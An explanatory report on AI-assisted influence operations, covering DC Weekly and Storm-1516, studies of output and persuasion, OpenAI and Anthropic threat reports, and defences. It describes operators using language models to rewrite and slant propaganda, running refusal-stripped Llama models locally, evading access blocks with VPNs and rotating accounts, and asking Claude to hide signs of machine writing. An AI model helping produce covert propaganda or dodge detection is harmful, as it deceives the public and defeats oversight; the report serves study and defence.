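DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023. The operation used the site to give invented stories what looked like an independent source. One story claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media and members of the US Congress repeated it. The site's thousands of other articles probably served mainly to make it look like a working newsroom.

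Until September 2023, the operators copied these background articles from other outlets, mostly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit. They changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using a language model to rewrite articles, now largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is fairly certain, because from that day searches for the site's sentences no longer led to an original elsewhere. An article from that day also contained a leftover note crediting GPT-3.

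For *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect of AI. They found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch.

They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, and they had no similar site without AI for comparison. It also isn't obvious why AI would raise output, since copying and pasting an article takes hardly any work. A likely explanation is that AI gave the operators far more articles to choose from. Before, they needed sources that already had the right slant. With a language model, they could start from a mainstream or Russian-language report and have the model translate it if needed and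 add the slant. Leftover notes in some articles mention a cynical tone towards the US government and a preference for Republicans over Democrats. Others show that the model also scored candidate articles for importance, which probably made selection faster.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site's coverage became broader. They used a topic model, a statistical method, to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. From these shares, p₁ to p₂₈, they calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if the article covers only one topic and rises as it spreads over more. Average entropy rose by about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45.

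This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, not that the site covered more of them. A newspaper with 28 articles on 28 separate topics would score zero on this measure. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened. A separate analysis found that the subject matter shifted, with much more about guns and crime in October than in June. The shift remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, which was necessary because Hamas attacked Israel that October.

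To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers ran a survey modelled on the Stanford one. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the website about equally credible in both periods and were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles.

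These results, based on articles from a working campaign, support Goldstein and colleagues' findings, although the tasks were different. DC Weekly's model was given a whole article to rewrite, so it did not need to invent the details. The human-written articles used for comparison also differed, because DC Weekly's older articles were copied from established outlets rather than written by the operators. The survey also asked how far respondents agreed "with the author of the piece", which may encourage the polite agreement that worried Stafford.

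### What the articles reveal about their production

The operation behind DC Weekly, which researchers call Storm-1516, outlived the site and set up others like it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the operation's websites, some of which impersonated newspapers such as Le Monde, with 2,385 articles supplied by the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

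Researchers found that 50 of the 84 sites contained text a language model had left behind by mistake. An automated search flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total. In 81 of them, the model adopted an identity, often that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English, and 115 included the model's comments on its task. One article contained a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked off its instructions. The model had rewritten an existing article in French, removed mentions of other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and written favourably about Vladimir Putin.

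An editor would have deleted such notes, so the operators evidently published at least some of the articles without reading them. They seem to have skipped much of the selection that helped GPT-3 in the Stanford experiment, perhaps because they cared more about volume than about the quality of any one article.

The operators also made limited use of AI's ability to vary its wording. Even after the researchers removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The propaganda was vaguer and more negative than the newspaper articles, and its sentences contained quotations about a third as often. One article blamed Macron's government for worsening the economy by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

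AI may not have caused these differences, because the two sets of articles also had different publishers and purposes. The checklist accounts for some of them, since a model told to leave out other media will probably quote fewer people, but the full list comes from a single article. Icard and colleagues didn't check their automated search against human judgement, so the 9% is a rough estimate.

They then tried to identify the model. Their test relies on the fact that language models tend to change AI text less than human text when rewriting it. Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, had named three likely candidates from Meta's Llama 3 family, which anyone can download. All three changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as expected. But two models from the Mistral family did too, and one showed a larger difference than any Llama model, so the test supports Insikt's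 view but doesn't prove it.

In the 2023 paper *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and his co-authors asked whether propagandists would use general-purpose models or adapt some specially for influence work. If Insikt is right, its finding helps answer that question. Two of its three candidates are general models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Operators can run them on their own machines, where no AI company can see the output or close an account.

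### How far campaigns have reached

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the influence operations they find on their own services. Both rate an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which volume alone achieved very little. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that apparently did political work for paying clients. The operation used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write new articles and give real ones a political slant. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, promoted them through 70 matching X accounts, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Most of the articles attracted little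 visible interest from real people, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic says it intervened before the network could build an audience, so the network might have done better with more time.

Operations with an existing audience reached more people. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a radio station, which broadcast it daily, and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic put that operation in Category Four. Across Anthropic's nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media, though some items had small audiences. For example, a post that Anthropic matched to a Russian state outlet's Telegram channel in Moldova had about 2,000 views.

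OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to look credible. Operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and presented Russia favourably. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts about it, and seem to have copied the articles on its website. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, including one on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science. Typical posts received few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

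In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that did better. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the think tank's local staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians and seem to have written mostly original material. The operation also released fake audio. In one clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

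OpenAI gave Dark Clark a rating of 5, while most of the operations it tracks score 1 or 2. The evidence for its impact included fact-checks and official denials. These show that a story attracted attention, but officials may deny a dangerous rumour before many people believe it.

The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It received a 4, although Johnson reports that many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. Comments are a poor measure of readership, but the case suggests that a campaign can publish articles in real outlets without reaching many people.

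Exact figures for reach are rare. In a 2025 update on an operation that used the name Newstop Africa, OpenAI reported that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's videos, which used an AI newsreader, did better, with up to 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that other accounts or the media had picked them up.

All these cases come from companies that have an interest in showing that they catch abuse early. They cover only the users the companies caught, so they leave out most of what a campaign does with a model on its own machines. The low ratings may therefore reflect the operations that were easiest to find more than AI propaganda in general.

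Other researchers agree that AI has changed production. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the analysis firm Graphika, that campaigns using AI now produce more content, and faster. People still run these campaigns. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of AI agents conducting influence operations at scale, though the technology was advancing quickly.

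AI can also help spread a campaign's claims by repeating them to people who ask about them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Someone who had never seen the video could hear its claims from a service they trusted. A single episode doesn't show how common this is, but a campaign can reach readers this way without a large network of fake accounts.

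### Attention without persuasion

The best measurement of how far a campaign's stories can spread comes from research on Storm-1516. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, discussed this newer work with Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Linvill and Warren followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed luxuries, including one in which his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could track that story by counting posts that contained both words. In the week after its release, the average story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

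That is a large share for a foreign campaign, but it counts posts rather than people, and would include posts that mocked or denied the story. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which are more likely to have been noticed. The result does not depend on the quality of AI writing, because the campaign relied mainly on social media influencers to carry its stories to people inclined to believe them.

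Linvill thinks Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, not necessarily what they think. Politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion and respond to it. If he is right, a campaign could succeed with stories that persuade hardly anyone, and a survey asking whether readers agree with them would miss the effect. A site like DC Weekly would still be useful to such a campaign, because its many ordinary articles make the invented ones look like news.

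It remains unclear whether these campaigns also change beliefs. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Her caution fits the evidence, since the DC Weekly survey measured agreement among people recruited to read the articles, and the study of X measured attention but not beliefs. To test whether exposure to a campaign changes beliefs, researchers would have to compare the later opinions of people who came across its material in daily life with those of similar people who had not.

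### Defences

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, the 2023 report by CSET, OpenAI and the Observatory, groups defences by the stage at which they act. Developers can change how they build models or restrict who uses them, platforms can limit how content spreads, and schools or the media can help people judge what they read. In the propaganda study, Goldstein, Chao and their co-authors favoured the later stages, recommending finding fake accounts and websites regardless of who wrote the text, labelling AI content, and teaching readers.

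The company reports help explain why restricting access isn't enough. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and Anthropic does not offer its models in Iran, but operators in both countries got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A campaign with its own copy of Llama doesn't need an account. Still, access controls give companies a chance to notice an operation early. OpenAI discovered the wider campaign around the Burke Institute because it was investigating AI-generated social media posts.

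These cases most strongly support searching for fake accounts and sites. Anthropic connected the 70 news sites by their shared hosting and by registration dates that all fell within ten weeks. On one day in September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. All of these clues would have been just as useful if people had written every article.

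Exposure doesn't stop a determined operator. After the BBC report on DC Weekly, the same operation soon had several similar sites, and AI makes it cheap to fill new ones with articles. The 84 French sites have all shut down, yet Linvill said in December 2026 that Storm-1516 had released new stories the week before. Exposure also works less well when the outlet is real, as with the radio station in the Central African Republic or the publications that accepted articles from Iran's invented journalists. In those cases, it would help more if editors checked who their contributors were.

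Labeling AI propaganda is difficult in practice because propagandists won't label their own work. Some users in Anthropic's report asked Claude to remove signs of machine writing. A platform could add the labels itself, but Icard and colleagues note that detectors trained on some models' output often do poorly on text from others. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output, require access to the model that writes the text, so they are little use against operators who run their own models.

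Even an accurate label may not protect readers much. Chatbots won signatures in the British petition experiments even though nobody hid that they were AI, but the same may not hold for articles. An "AI-generated" label also omits who paid for the article, which is what readers of covert propaganda most need to know. Honest publishers use AI too, and DC Weekly was already deceptive when all its articles were copies of human work.

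Lessons in spotting AI text have the same problem. Readers could learn to look for leftover instructions or a lack of named sources, but operators can fix both with a little editing, and the search found no leftovers in most of the French articles. Lessons would probably help more if they taught people to check where a story comes from and whether outlets they already know have confirmed it. Those checks would also have worked against the yacht story, whoever wrote it.
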